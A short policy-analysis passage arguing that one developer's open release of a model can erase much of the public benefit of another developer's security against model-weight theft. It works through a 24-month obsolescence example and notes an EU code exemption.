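When one developer openly releases a model, it can reduce the public benefit of other developers' security. Suppose a stolen model would be useful to criminals for 24 months before becoming obsolete. If no other model could replace it, preventing the theft denies them all 24 months of use. If a rival openly releases an equally capable model after six months, preventing the theft denies them only six. The EU code similarly exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is already available for download. Another developer's release can therefore remove most of the public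 benefit of the level 5 security a company has paid for, and none of the security promises made in 2023 would have prevented such a release.
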